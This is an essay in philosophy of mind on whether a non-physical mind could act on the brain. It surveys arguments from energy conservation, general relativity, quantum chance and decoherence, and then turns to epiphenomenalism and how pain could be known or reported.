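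An example shows why sameness over time matters. Imagine that gravity were weaker on Mondays. On Monday you could lift a one-kilogram weight by a metre at a cost of 9 joules, and on Tuesday you could let it fall and get 10 joules back. You would gain a joule every week from nowhere. If gravity never changed, the lift would cost exactly what the fall returned. Pitts works out the general case. For a mass *m* at height *z*, when the strength of gravity *g* varies, the energy *E* changes at the rate

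d*E*/d*t* = *mz* × d*g*/d*t*

which is zero whenever *g* is constant.

Suppose a woman decides to raise her arm and her soul acts on her brain. It acts on Earth today, not on the Moon or a hundred years ago. The equations for her brain then contain an influence that changes with time and place, just as the equations for the weight contain a changing *g*. By the converse of Noether's theorem, energy and momentum are not conserved in her brain at that moment.

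Interaction and strict conservation are therefore incompatible, so the critics of dualism are right that interactionists cannot have both. But Pitts (2022), in *On Two Slights to Noether's First Theorem*, also argues that the objection is circular unless neuroscience supplies the evidence. Conservation holds in the woman's brain only if the laws there are the same as everywhere else, and they are the same only if no soul is acting on it. A critic who takes conservation in brains as a premise has therefore assumed what the interactionist denies. Evidence from steam engines does not help, since nobody believed that souls act on them.

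The charge of circularity is fair against Dennett and Churchland, who treat conservation as settled for every system. It is less fair against a physicalist who argues by induction that conservation probably holds in brains, because it has held wherever anyone has tested it and brains are made of ordinary matter. Melnyk's argument for closure generalises in the same way and has the same weakness.

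Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, admit that without any arguments for interactionism, making an exception for brains would be like believing that conservation holds everywhere except on Venus. They think such arguments exist and make the exception reasonable. But many of the best-known arguments for dualism, such as the one about Mary in her black-and-white room, show at most that experience is not physical, and would be just as good if experience had no effects. To justify an exception for brains, a dualist needs an argument that minds act on them, such as Swinburne's claim that nobody could have good evidence to the contrary.

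### Attempts to keep both

Many dualists have tried to show that a mind can act on the brain without violating conservation. Cucu and Pitts examine several of these attempts and think they all fail.

E. J. Lowe suggested that the mind might change physical constants, very slightly and only inside the brain. It might alter the strength of gravity, for example, or the charge on the electron. The mind would exert no force of its own, so Lowe thought it would not create or destroy any energy. But this is the weight that is lighter on Mondays. Cucu and Pitts check it in a simple model of a physical field, φ, which has one value at each point, and a "constant", *k*, which the mind can vary. When they calculate the flow of energy, a source term is left over:

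*s* = ½φ² × ∂*k*/∂*t*

This is zero only if *k* is constant over time or the field itself is zero. A similar term for momentum appears if *k* varies from place to place.

Other dualists, including the philosopher C. D. Broad, have proposed that the mind moves energy around without changing the total, for example by adding some to one neuron and removing the same amount from another. But the continuity equation would still fail at both neurons, because energy would appear at one and vanish at the other without travelling between them. Cucu and Pitts compare this to making up for one robbery by committing another. They also find it hard to think of any mechanism that would make the amounts match.

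Broad's subtler example shows that Dennett was wrong to say that changing a particle's path always takes energy. A pendulum's string constantly changes the bob's direction but gives it no energy, because it always pulls at right angles to the bob's motion. A mind could likewise push a particle at right angles to its motion. Collins, himself a dualist, accepts the point about energy but notes that the push would still change the particle's momentum, which is the objection Leibniz raised against Descartes's followers. An equal and opposite push on a second particle would keep the total momentum the same, but momentum would still not be conserved in any region that contained only one of the two.

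Another suggestion is that minds have their own energy and exchange it with the brain. The philosopher W. D. Hart imagined a disembodied person whose visual experience draws a little energy from the light passing through the place she is looking from. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief would balance the 0.002 joules of kinetic energy in a one-gram object moving at two metres a second. Nobody knows how to convert joules into belief.

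White (2017) argues in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism* that if scientists found that a brain gained energy whenever a certain mental event occurred, and that nothing physical had supplied it, they could attribute the added energy to the mental event. Wolfgang Pauli did something similar in 1930 when he proposed an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. But the neutrino also had other effects, which experimenters used to detect it in 1956. If the only evidence for a mind's energy is that including it makes the totals balance, it is just the source term *s* renamed.

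White's position is easier to defend in principle than this makes it seem. An electron near a moving magnet is also subject to an influence that changes with time, and the electron's energy alone is not conserved. Physicists restore conservation by including the magnet in the system. They could include the mind too, if it obeyed equations of the same kind. Cucu and Pitts reply that such a mind would be governed by something like field equations, with no obvious place for reasons, beliefs or desires. Some dualists might accept this, as Chalmers's imaginary creatures would have to, since a program runs their minds. Dualists who believe in souls because they believe in free choice probably would not accept it.

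The remaining way to keep strict conservation is for the mind to make no difference to what happens physically. On Saad's theory, a pain causes exactly what the brain state would have caused anyway, so every particle moves as the equations for matter predict. The overdetermination view also keeps conservation this way, but most interactionists find both views unattractive because the mind makes no physical difference.

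### Two replies, and Einstein's equations

In 1981 Edward Averill and B. F. Keating gave what Pitts considers the best reply before his own. They argued that energy and momentum stay constant in a system only if no outside force acts on it. If the mind is an outside force, as interactionists believe, it breaks no true law when it changes the brain's energy. They thought a mind could exert a force without having any energy to lose. White finds this hard to understand, but Pitts defends it with the changing-gravity example, in which *g* affects the weight without having any energy of its own in the equations. Averill and Keating did not use Noether's converse or the local form of the law. Their reply is still correct, though it gives no reason to believe that such a force exists.

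Collins thinks dualists can do better, because physics already contains interactions to which energy conservation does not apply. His main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Most physicists think the theory does not meaningfully define how much energy a gravitational field has in a particular place. A passing gravitational wave gives a detector energy by shaking it, but nobody can say where that energy was beforehand. Light left over from the early universe also loses energy as space expands, and the lost energy does not go into anything else. Collins suggests that a mind might change the energy of a brain in the same way.

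He also points out that no energy passes between entangled particles, which Vaught used against the pairing problem. This is a weaker precedent because nothing an experimenter does to one particle changes how often each result turns up for the other, whereas a soul that moves an arm has to change what neurons do.

Pitts thinks Collins has general relativity backwards. Noether's theorem derives conservation laws from symmetries, and general relativity has infinitely many of the relevant symmetries, so formally it has more conservation laws than earlier theories. Most physicists doubt that these extra laws describe real amounts of energy, because the amounts depend on how we choose to label points in space and time. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), Pitts therefore looks for an argument that does not depend on them.

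Pitts starts from a challenge by the physicist Sean Carroll. The equation for how electrons behave has passed every test at everyday energies, and Carroll asked what term a soul would add to it. Pitts objects that nobody ran those tests inside brains, but he thinks it is a good question. He tries adding the simplest possible influence to general relativity, represented by a single number at each point of space and time.

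Einstein's equations set the curvature of space and time equal to a quantity that describes the energy and momentum of matter. The geometry guarantees that the curvature side satisfies a conservation condition at every point, so the matter side must satisfy it too. In earlier theories, an outside influence could add energy to matter and the equations would still have solutions. In general relativity, such an influence usually violates the condition and leaves the equations with no solution. Pitts finds that an influence described by a single number at each point is allowed only if that number is the same at every place and time. A decision to raise an arm would not affect every place and time equally, so this kind of influence must be zero.

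This gives the old objection some force, because the argument starts by allowing minds an influence, and the equations then exclude it. Even a small influence is excluded, since any variation upsets the balance.

The result is limited, however, because the balance amounts to only four conditions, one for time and one for each dimension of space. Pitts reports that these can force up to four such numbers to be zero, but that the equations no longer exclude an influence that takes more than four numbers to describe. A decision that affected thousands of synapses in different ways might well need more than four. So general relativity counts against the simplest models of a soul's influence, but it does little to challenge dualists who never believed in a simple one. The calculation also leaves out quantum physics, which physicists have not yet fully combined with general relativity.

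### The size of a trigger

Several nineteenth-century scientists, including the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, pointed out that a mind might need very little energy to act on the brain. When a finger fires a gun, the bullet's energy comes from the powder, not the finger. A nerve cell also stores energy, which it releases when its channels open, and a mind might only have to trigger that release.

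We can estimate how small the push could be. Molecules in the brain are always jostling one another, and at body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the typical energy of this jostling is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A push has to be larger than this to have a reliable effect. Suppose it is ten times larger, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Random jostling rarely supplies that much energy at one spot, because the odds fall exponentially with energy, to roughly one in 22,000 at this level.

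The brain uses about 20 joules every second, nearly 500 billion billion times the energy of one push. If a decision needed a push at each of 10,000 synapses, the total would still be only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Measuring the heat from a head will not refute interactionism, because even an instrument that could measure the brain's energy use to one part in a million would miss anything smaller than 20 millionths of a joule in a second, which is enough for more than 400 trillion pushes.

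Even a push this small would break the exact law, because the continuity equation has zero on its right-hand side and 4 × 10⁻²⁰ is not zero. The comparison with a finger on a trigger is also misleading in one respect. The finger gets its energy from the body's food, so total energy is conserved once we count that source, but a soul's push would have no such supply. An interactionist can therefore say that a tiny violation is consistent with every measurement anyone has made, but not that it is consistent with the exact law. Since those measurements would not have detected so small a violation, a critic cannot cite them as proof that the law is exact in brains. Some physicists take seriously theories of quantum measurement in which energy conservation fails slightly, so a small failure is not absurd in itself.

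A soul's push, however small, would also violate causal closure if it made even one neuron fire that would otherwise have stayed silent. A push too weak to detect in the brain's energy use could still be detectable in how often its neurons fire. Pitts similarly says that in physics generally, it is usually easier to test whether the equations of motion hold than to test conservation directly.

He quotes a 1999 study by Wilson, who looked for the smallest disturbance that would let a mind influence a nerve cell, for example by opening sodium channels or releasing transmitter at a synapse. Wilson concluded that this disturbance would be significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows, and so would violate energy conservation. If that is right, a mind could not push on neurons within the limits of quantum uncertainty, and an interactionist who wants energy to be exactly conserved would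 need a mind that chooses among quantum outcomes without adding any energy.

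## Could a mind act through quantum chance?

Some dualists propose that the mind acts without violating energy conservation by choosing among quantum outcomes instead of pushing matter around. For many events, quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each possible result, using a formula called the Born rule. On the usual understanding, nothing physical determines which result occurs. If some events in the brain are like this, a mind might determine their results.

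In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) argue that probabilistic physics leaves room for experience to have effects. They think Chalmers's early property dualism made experience powerless only because he assumed a kind of causal closure that belongs to classical physics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* says there is no reasonable doubt that quantum events occur in the brain, but that researchers disagree about whether they matter for mental activity. To matter, a tiny event has to produce an effect as large as a movement. Georgiev (2014), in *Monte Carlo simulation of quantum Zeno effect in the brain*, describes how it might. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches about −55 millivolts, and close to that threshold the opening of a single channel can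 decide whether it fires. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and Georgiev expects thousands of them to be this close to the threshold every second.

### Beck and Eccles at the synapse

John Eccles, who had defended interactionism with Popper, made the best-known proposal of this kind with the physicist Friedrich Beck in 1992. An impulse that reaches a synapse does not always release transmitter. Beck and Eccles suggested that the transfer of an electron in the membrane triggers the release, which would make it a quantum event with a definite probability. Eccles also thought that consciousness consists of elementary mental units, "psychons", each acting on its own bundle of dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals. Each bundle has a large number of synapses. Closer to Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes their hypothesis that an intention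 works "by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis", the release of transmitter.

The proposal needs only a small influence at each synapse, because many small changes together could make a neuron fire. But quantum mechanics fixes the chance of each possible result, including the release of neurotransmitter. An intention that raised the chance of release would therefore break probabilistic closure, the principle that earlier physical events fix the chance of every physical event.

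### Ten thousand impulses

Suppose 10,000 impulses arrive at a release site where physics gives each a 0.25 chance of causing a release. The expected number of releases is 2,500. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays by luck, is √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 43. A mind that raised the chance to 0.26 would add 100 releases on average, or 2.3 standard deviations. Luck alone would produce a count that high in about one in a hundred experiments. Over a million impulses, the same change would add 10,000 releases on average, or 23 standard deviations, an excess too large to attribute to luck.

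The mind could avoid this by keeping the total at 2,500 and changing only when the releases happen. Suppose the person intends to act in half of the 10,000 trials, and the mind places 2,000 of the releases in those trials.

| What the mind does | Trials counted | Expected releases | Actual releases | Standard deviations from expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance to 0.26 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 above |
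| Raises the chance to 0.26 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 260,000 | 23 above |
| Moves releases to the intended trials | All 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Moves releases to the intended trials | The 5,000 with the intention | 1,250 | 2,000 | 24 above |
| Moves releases to the intended trials | The 5,000 without it | 1,250 | 500 | 24 below |

An experimenter who counted only the total would notice nothing. One who sorted the trials by intention would find an enormous effect.

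The dualist therefore faces a dilemma. If releases sorted by intention occur at rates that differ from the physical chances, probabilistic closure is false and an experiment could show it. If the rates match those chances, a release is no more likely when the person wants one than when they don't, so the intention has made no difference.

A dualist might answer that the mind picks every outcome but its choices happen to match the odds. The mind would then have to choose a release on a quarter of occasions, and its choices could not follow any reason that an experimenter could use to sort the trials. If the mind makes somebody reach for a cup more often when thirsty by choosing releases, sorting the trials by thirst would reveal a departure from the odds. Gambini and Pullin face the same difficulty, because they hold that the regularities of physics, including the probabilistic ones, have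 no exceptions.

The experiment would be difficult because an intention comes with its own brain activity, which could change the amount of calcium at the release site and so raise the physical chance of release on those trials to 0.4. The result would again be 24 standard deviations, even if no non-physical mind had acted. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to know the chance physics gives for the full state of the site on each trial, and nobody can yet measure that state in an awake person.

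### Stapp and the repeated question

The physicist Henry Stapp tried to show how the mind could influence the brain without violating the Born rule. Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard (2005), in *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology*, begin with the calcium ions that trigger the release of neurotransmitter. These ions enter the nerve ending through channels less than a nanometre wide. By the uncertainty principle, confining an ion so tightly makes its sideways speed uncertain, so its possible positions fan out and it may or may not reach the trigger. Across trillions of nerve endings, the brain develops into a spread of possibilities, some of which contain different plans of action, such as fighting or fleeing a shadowy figure.

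The quantum spread is small compared with the effect of heat. Confining a calcium ion to one nanometre makes its sideways speed uncertain by at least 0.8 metres a second, but at body temperature the ion typically moves sideways at about 250 metres a second. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* similarly argues that the whole brain is unpredictable mainly because it has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Stapp could reply that collisions magnify small differences, so the quantum spread may still determine where an ion ends up.

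In Stapp's theory, something has to turn this spread into one course of events, and it happens in two steps:

1. The person's mind puts a yes-or-no question to the brain, for example whether it is in the pattern that leads to raising an arm.
2. Nature gives the answer, with the chances that the Born rule lays down.

No known law determines which question the mind asks or when, and Stapp calls the choice free in that sense. The only effect of mental effort is to make the questions come faster.

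Speed matters because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent observation stops a system from changing. In Georgiev's model of an ion channel, an electron can sit in any of three positions, A, B or C. If it starts in A and nothing disturbs it, it will definitely be in C after a certain time. If something checks its position eight times along the way, there is a 93 percent chance of finding it in A at the first check. Each time it is found there, it starts again, so the chance of finding it in A at all eight checks is about 54 percent. With 80 checks, the chance is 94 percent. Stapp thinks effort can hold a plan of action in place in the same way until the body carries it out.

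This ingenious proposal does not avoid the dilemma, even though it lets the mind influence the result without changing the odds of any answer. Whether the arm rises would depend on how often the mind asks its question, and earlier physical events do not settle that, so probabilistic closure is false. If trials were sorted by effort, plans in the high-effort trials would last longer than physics predicts for an unobserved brain. De Barros (2014), in *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind*, also objects that Stapp's use of the Zeno effect is circular. A mind that can observe its brain in this way is already acting on matter, which is what the proposal was meant to explain.

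### Decoherence

A system is in a superposition when its quantum state combines several possibilities, such as two different positions for an electron. In the right experiment, these possibilities interfere with each other, as overlapping waves do. Decoherence is the loss of this interference when the surroundings become correlated with the system, for example when a water molecule bounces off an ion and carries away information about where the ion was.

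Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast quantum superpositions break down in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places at once. Collisions would destroy the superposition of a single ion in roughly 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A collision with any one of the million ions is enough to destroy the neuron's superposition, so it would last only about a millionth as long, or 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain processes involved in thought are far slower, taking between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

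| What is in superposition | Estimated time before decoherence | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | Tegmark |
| One ion on both sides of a membrane | 10⁻¹⁴ seconds | Tegmark |
| A microtubule | 10⁻¹³ seconds | Tegmark |
| A microtubule, recalculated | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | Hameroff and colleagues |
| The spin of a phosphorus nucleus, in solution | About 1 second | Fisher |
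| The same spin, inside a Posner molecule | About 10⁵ seconds, or just over a day | Fisher |

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff think that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hameroff and two colleagues objected that Tegmark had analysed a model that was not theirs and had made a mistake about temperature. Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, report the longer times that Hameroff's group calculated, but add that nobody understands how events in microtubules would affect the whole brain. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) points out that estimates for this proposal span twelve orders of magnitude, because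 the method depends on disputed details of the cell. It also describes how the physicist Matthew Fisher moved the discussion to phosphorus nuclei, whose spins are much better shielded.

Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, questions Tegmark's assumption that each collision is independent of the one before. If the surroundings have a short memory, decoherence starts more slowly, and Dewan's formula gives a time equal to the square root of the product of Tegmark's time and the length of the memory. In the fluid of a neuron, the memory lasts about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so the formula gives 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. This is a thousand times longer than Tegmark's 10⁻²⁰ but still too short to matter for a neuron, as Dewan accepts. He thinks the memory might be longer in microtubules, so the question remains open for them.

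Decoherence is a serious problem for theories that need a superposition to last. It is much less of a problem for the simple idea that a mind settles what chance leaves open, because decoherence does not select a result. It leaves a set of nearly classical alternatives, each with its own probability. Stapp relied on this, saying in *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* (2000) that decoherence does not weaken the effect of mental effort. Schwartz and colleagues welcome decoherence because it reduces the brain's state to alternatives that neuroscientists can describe.

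Georgiev tested this claim by adding decoherence to his model. The mind can still check the electron's position as often as it likes, but the surroundings now become correlated with the electron's energy. Each time this disturbance happens, an electron that was in A has only a 3 in 8 chance of still being there. The chance that it stays in A through ten disturbances is (3/8)¹⁰, or about one in 18,000, and the mind cannot improve this by checking more often.

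Stapp had complained that an earlier version of the objection used a system with only two states and left out collapse, the change from several possibilities to one. In response, Georgiev proved that a mind's questions, averaged over their possible answers, can never make the probabilities less spread out, whatever the number of states. Including collapse does not change the average. The questions therefore cannot hold a brain in a state that its surroundings are pushing it out of. If the mind checks the same quantity as the surroundings do, the surroundings already hold the state in place and the mind adds nothing. This seems to defeat Stapp's mechanism unless some part of the brain is shielded from decoherence, a possibility Georgiev leaves open.

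### Consciousness as the cause of collapse

In textbook quantum mechanics, a superposition collapses when somebody measures it, but physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, develop this idea into a more exact theory without endorsing it. On this theory, it is a basic law that conscious states resist superposition. When someone looks at a measuring device that is in a superposition of two readings, the superposition spreads to the eye and then to the brain. It collapses when it reaches the brain states that go with experience, because otherwise the person would be seeing both readings.

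The theory that consciousness causes quantum collapse can be physicalist, if consciousness is a complex physical property. In its dualist form, one law describes how brain states produce experiences and another describes how experiences cause collapse, so the brain and the mind affect each other. Chalmers and McQueen observe that many physicists reject this theory because it is dualist, while many philosophers reject dualism because they think physics leaves no room for a mind to act. Neither is a good reason to reject the theory and dualism together, since collapse appears to leave that room.

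The simplest version of the theory that consciousness causes collapse fails because of the Zeno effect. If consciousness could never enter a superposition, it would behave as if it were being observed continuously and could never change, so nobody could wake up from a nap. Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of experiences but make them unstable. They compare collapse to two gamblers who start with 60 and 40 dollars and bet a dollar at a time on coin tosses until one of them has everything. The first gambler wins 60 percent of the time. In the same way, the Born rule sets each possible experience's starting share, and the process ends when one experience has the whole share. Superpositions of very different experiences collapse sooner. People may therefore often be in brief superpositions of experiences without being able to notice, which Chalmers and McQueen consider a significant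 drawback.

Chalmers and McQueen propose several tests. Experimenters have found interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, so if consciousness causes quick collapse, those molecules are not conscious. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole, implies that even some tiny feedback circuits are slightly conscious. If a quantum computer could hold such a circuit in a lasting superposition of different experiences, that theory and quick collapse could not both be true. Chalmers and McQueen think it would be foolhardy to bet against quantum computers doing this. A defender of the collapse view could still say that consciousness needs a larger system. The most direct test would look for interference in a human being isolated from all surroundings, but they admit that this may never be possible.

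McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, designed a suitable circuit and found a problem. Two photons keep swapping places, and each can be in state 0 or 1, so the pair has four states, which the theory treats as four different experiences. Two experiences are 2 apart if one photon differs and 4 apart if both do. The simplest collapse law gives each experience a number and makes collapse faster the further apart the numbers are. Giving 01 the number 0, 00 the number 2 and 10 the number 4 puts those three the right distances apart. But 11 has to be 2 away from both 01 and 10, so its number must also be 2. It then has the same number as 00, although the two experiences should be 4 apart.

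Describing each experience with more numbers solves the problem, but the law might then have to track more than 13,000 relations in a system of only five units. This makes the theory less simple than it looked, and perhaps harder to test. In the newest version of integrated information theory, all four states of the circuit are the same experience, so the circuit would not test the proposal.

Decoherence does not threaten the theory, because consciousness selects among brain states that have already decohered. But the selection follows the Born rule. Suppose a person's brain is in a superposition of two decisions, to lift the left hand or the right. The experience of choosing the left collapses the brain into the matching state, and the left hand goes up. The chance of this is the same as if something unconscious had caused the collapse. Chalmers and McQueen grant that most of this objection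 is correct. Creatures without consciousness, whose brain states triggered collapse directly, would behave in the same way and would also say "I am conscious". They reply that in our world consciousness is the cause, and that we need no stronger role for it.

Their theory therefore comes closest to avoiding the dilemma. Consciousness has a physical effect, since interference disappears, but it does not make any word or action more likely. Most interactionists want a larger role for consciousness, because they think pain makes people more likely to say "that hurts". Chalmers and McQueen mention that the role could be larger if perception obeyed the Born rule while decisions favoured intelligent actions more than the rule allows. They do not find this option attractive, and it would bring back the departures from physical chance that sorting by intention could reveal.

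### Experiments with random devices

Researchers have looked for such departures outside the body. They usually ask a volunteer to influence, by intention alone, a device that produces random ones and zeros, and then check whether the output leans the way the volunteer wanted. Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller combined 380 of these studies in a 2006 meta-analysis and found a statistically significant but very small effect. The results varied greatly between studies, and small studies found larger effects than big ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers tended to publish small studies only when they found an effect, and a simulation by Bösch and his colleagues showed that such a bias could account for all three findings.

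Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch (2018), in *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, ran an online experiment with 12,571 participants to test whether a mind can influence the outcomes of a random quantum process. The results were about ten times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the kind of effect they were testing for. They then noticed that the results seemed to fluctuate faster than a set of control data, and suggested that this might be a different kind of influence. Grote (2018), in a commentary on the paper, calculated that chance would produce fluctuations like these about 33 percent of the time.

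A more recent project tested a related claim, using analyses that the researchers had fixed in advance. The psychologist Daryl Bem had reported that people correctly guessed where a picture would appear, before a random device chose the place, 53.1 percent of the time instead of 50. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* did not reproduce this. In one of its studies, volunteers were right on 50.07 percent of 217,800 trials, with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. The project was looking for foresight, but somebody who could bias the device towards their own guess would also have scored above 50 percent. A shift of one percentage point, like the one at the release site, would have been about nine standard errors from chance.

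These results count strongly against a general power of minds over quantum events, but less against interactionism, since most interactionists think a mind acts only on its own brain. They may count more against Stapp's view, because Georgiev argued in earlier work that if mental effort could overcome decoherence in the brain, it could also affect nearby measuring devices.

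## Can a mind with no physical effects be known or reported?

Most interactionist theories require brain events that depart from the probabilities physics predicts, and nobody has found any. Epiphenomenalists do not need such events, because they deny that pain has physical effects. But then it is hard to see how someone who says "that hurts" could know that it does. Critics call epiphenomenalism self-stultifying, meaning that if it were true, nobody could know that it was. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, calls this objection the most powerful reason for rejecting it.

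### From the pain to the words

The argument has four steps:

1. To know about an event, you need a belief that the event helped to cause. You know that the kettle is boiling, for example, because the noise reaches your ears.
2. On epiphenomenalism, pain has no effects on the brain or the rest of the body.
3. If your belief that you are in pain helps to make you say so, the pain therefore did not cause that belief.
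4. So either you do not know that you are in pain, or your knowledge is not what makes you say so.

It seems to follow that you would have said "I am in pain" whether or not you were in pain, so your words are no evidence that you are, even to you. The same goes for everything epiphenomenalists have written in defence of their view.

The first step is too strong as it stands. You know that the sun will set tonight, although tonight's sunset has not caused anything yet, because the sunset and your belief are both connected to the Earth's rotation. A belief can therefore count as knowledge without being an effect of what it is about, but epiphenomenalists still have to explain what connects a belief about pain to the pain.

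### The zombie twin

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin, living in a universe with the same physical laws as ours. The twin writes chapters about the mystery of consciousness, says he loves deep greens and purples, and argues with materialists. Everything he believes about his experiences is false. But because his brain and body work exactly as Chalmers's do, the same explanation accounts for the chapters both of them write, and consciousness plays no part in it.

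Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. It arises from four claims, all of which he thought were probably true:

- The physical world is causally closed.
- The physical facts settle what we judge and say about consciousness.
- The physical facts do not logically guarantee that there is any consciousness.
- We know that we are conscious.

The first two claims imply that there is a complete physical explanation of why people say they are conscious. Given the third, that explanation would work equally well if nobody were conscious, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth. When we reliably judge that something is true, its being true usually helps explain the judgment. For example, we say there is water in a glass partly because there is. By contrast, we can explain beliefs about UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, and those beliefs may well be false.

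Chalmers doesn't find it very troubling that experience is irrelevant to walking around a room, or even to judging that a tomato is red. He finds it more troubling that experience is irrelevant to judgments about experience itself. This problem also affects some views other than epiphenomenalism. On the view Chalmers took from Russell, experience helps cause our words, but a physical account of why we say we are conscious still wouldn't need to mention experience.

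Chalmers suggests that any intelligent system with direct access to its own perceptions, such as a brain, might talk about consciousness even if consciousness did not make it do so. If we asked such a system how it knew that there was a red tricycle in front of it, it would more naturally say that it saw the tricycle than that the information had turned up in its database. If we kept asking, it might well end up describing an inner quality of seeing that it could not analyse further.

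Physicalists such as Dennett can use this against dualism. If we can explain why people believe in non-physical experience without supposing that there is any, the belief seems to be an illusion, and dualism loses its main support. Chalmers replies that we find consciousness in ourselves rather than introducing it to explain what people say, so it would still need explaining even if we understood everything people had said about it. He thinks that the view that we have only judgments, and no experiences beyond them, denies the evidence. This reply persuades people who already accept that we have such experiences, but it does not show that we do, and the zombie twin would defend the claim just as firmly.

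### Robinson's two diagrams

Robinson answers the objection by comparing the two dualist accounts of what happens in the brain. Suppose that brain state P1 produces a pain and is followed by brain events P2 and then P3, which leads to the words "I am in terrible pain". On interactionism, P1 causes the pain, which causes P2. On epiphenomenalism, P1 causes both the pain and P2. On both views, P2 causes P3.

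| Question | Interactionism | Epiphenomenalism |
|---|---|---|
| What directly causes P2? | The pain | P1 |
| What directly causes P3? | P2 | P2 |
| Would P3 normally happen if there had been no pain? | No | No |
| Would P3 happen if P1 occurred but somehow produced no pain? | No | Yes |

Nobody thinks that interactionists lack knowledge of their pains merely because P3 is one step removed from the pain. Robinson asks what makes P3 convey knowledge of the pain on their view. P3 contains no record of whether it came from the pain or from the pain's cause, but it would not be happening unless there had just been a pain (the third row of the table). This is also true on epiphenomenalism, so the epiphenomenalist has as much right to claim knowledge. Critics can object that only the interactionist's P3 has the pain among its causes. Robinson thinks this matters only because it ensures that P3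 would not happen without the pain, which the epiphenomenalist's common cause also ensures.

This is a good answer to the claim that knowledge always requires causation. A doctor who sees a measles rash knows that the patient probably has a fever, although the virus causes both and neither causes the other. But the doctor knows this because other people have examined both rashes and fevers and found that they go together. On epiphenomenalism, nobody can examine brain events and pains separately and record that they go together, because pains have no effect on what anyone writes. As the fourth row shows, if the law that joins P1 to pain stopped holding tomorrow, people would go on saying "I am in terrible pain" and nothing in their brains would register the change.

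### Acquaintance

Chalmers thinks we are certain that we are conscious, and that a reliable link to our experiences could not give us this certainty. Even if our beliefs about pain were nearly always true, we could not be certain that the link was working at a given moment, just as we cannot be certain that we are not dreaming. He makes the same objection to causal accounts, since a causal link might also have failed.

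Chalmers proposes that having a pain justifies your belief that you are in pain. Anyone who has an experience is thereby in contact with it, through a relation he calls acquaintance, which is more basic than belief and involves no causal chain. His zombie twin forms the same judgments by the same brain processes but has no pain to justify them. When critics object that Chalmers would have held the belief even without the experience, he answers "So what?", because he does have the experience that serves as his evidence, even though he would lack it in the case they describe.

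In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), Chalmers adds that an experience can be part of a belief about it. If you attend to a feeling and think "I am having *this*", the feeling fixes what you mean by "this", so the belief cannot be false. He does not claim the same certainty for ordinary beliefs such as "I am in pain", because they apply a concept you already had. For example, someone who expects to be burnt may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one.

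The philosopher Robert Kirk argued that if experiences have no effects, it is a mystery how we are acquainted with them. Suppose the brain processes that produce your experiences also produce tiny electrical currents with the same pattern, and that the currents have no effects. You would know nothing about the currents. If experiences are also by-products with no effects, it is unclear why you would be acquainted with them and not with the currents.

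Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, replies that Kirk combines a dualist view of experience with a physicalist view of the person who has it. If you are a brain, an experience that does nothing to the brain is as foreign to you as the currents are. But a dualist should say that you and your thoughts are at least partly made up of experiences. The itch is then part of the thought by which you notice it, much as you can think of a song by humming it to yourself, so nothing has to carry information from the itch to you. The currents are not part of anyone's experience, so nobody is acquainted with them.

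This seems to preserve private self-knowledge, if we accept her view of persons, but it does not explain how an experience could affect what a person says. The brain moves the tongue, and on epiphenomenalism neither the itch nor the thought that contains it affects the brain. When a person says "I know that I itch because I am acquainted with the itch", the knowledge may be real, but it does not explain why they said so.

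### Learning the word "pain"

Another reply appeals to how we learn the words for sensations. When a child looks at a red ball, the ball causes one brain event, and hearing adults say "red" causes another. After enough repetitions, the child's brain links the two kinds of event, so that the first comes to produce the word. On epiphenomenalism, the first kind of event also produces the child's sensation of red. So when the child later says "I see red", the report will correctly name the kind of sensation that red things normally cause in that child, as long as the brain is working properly.

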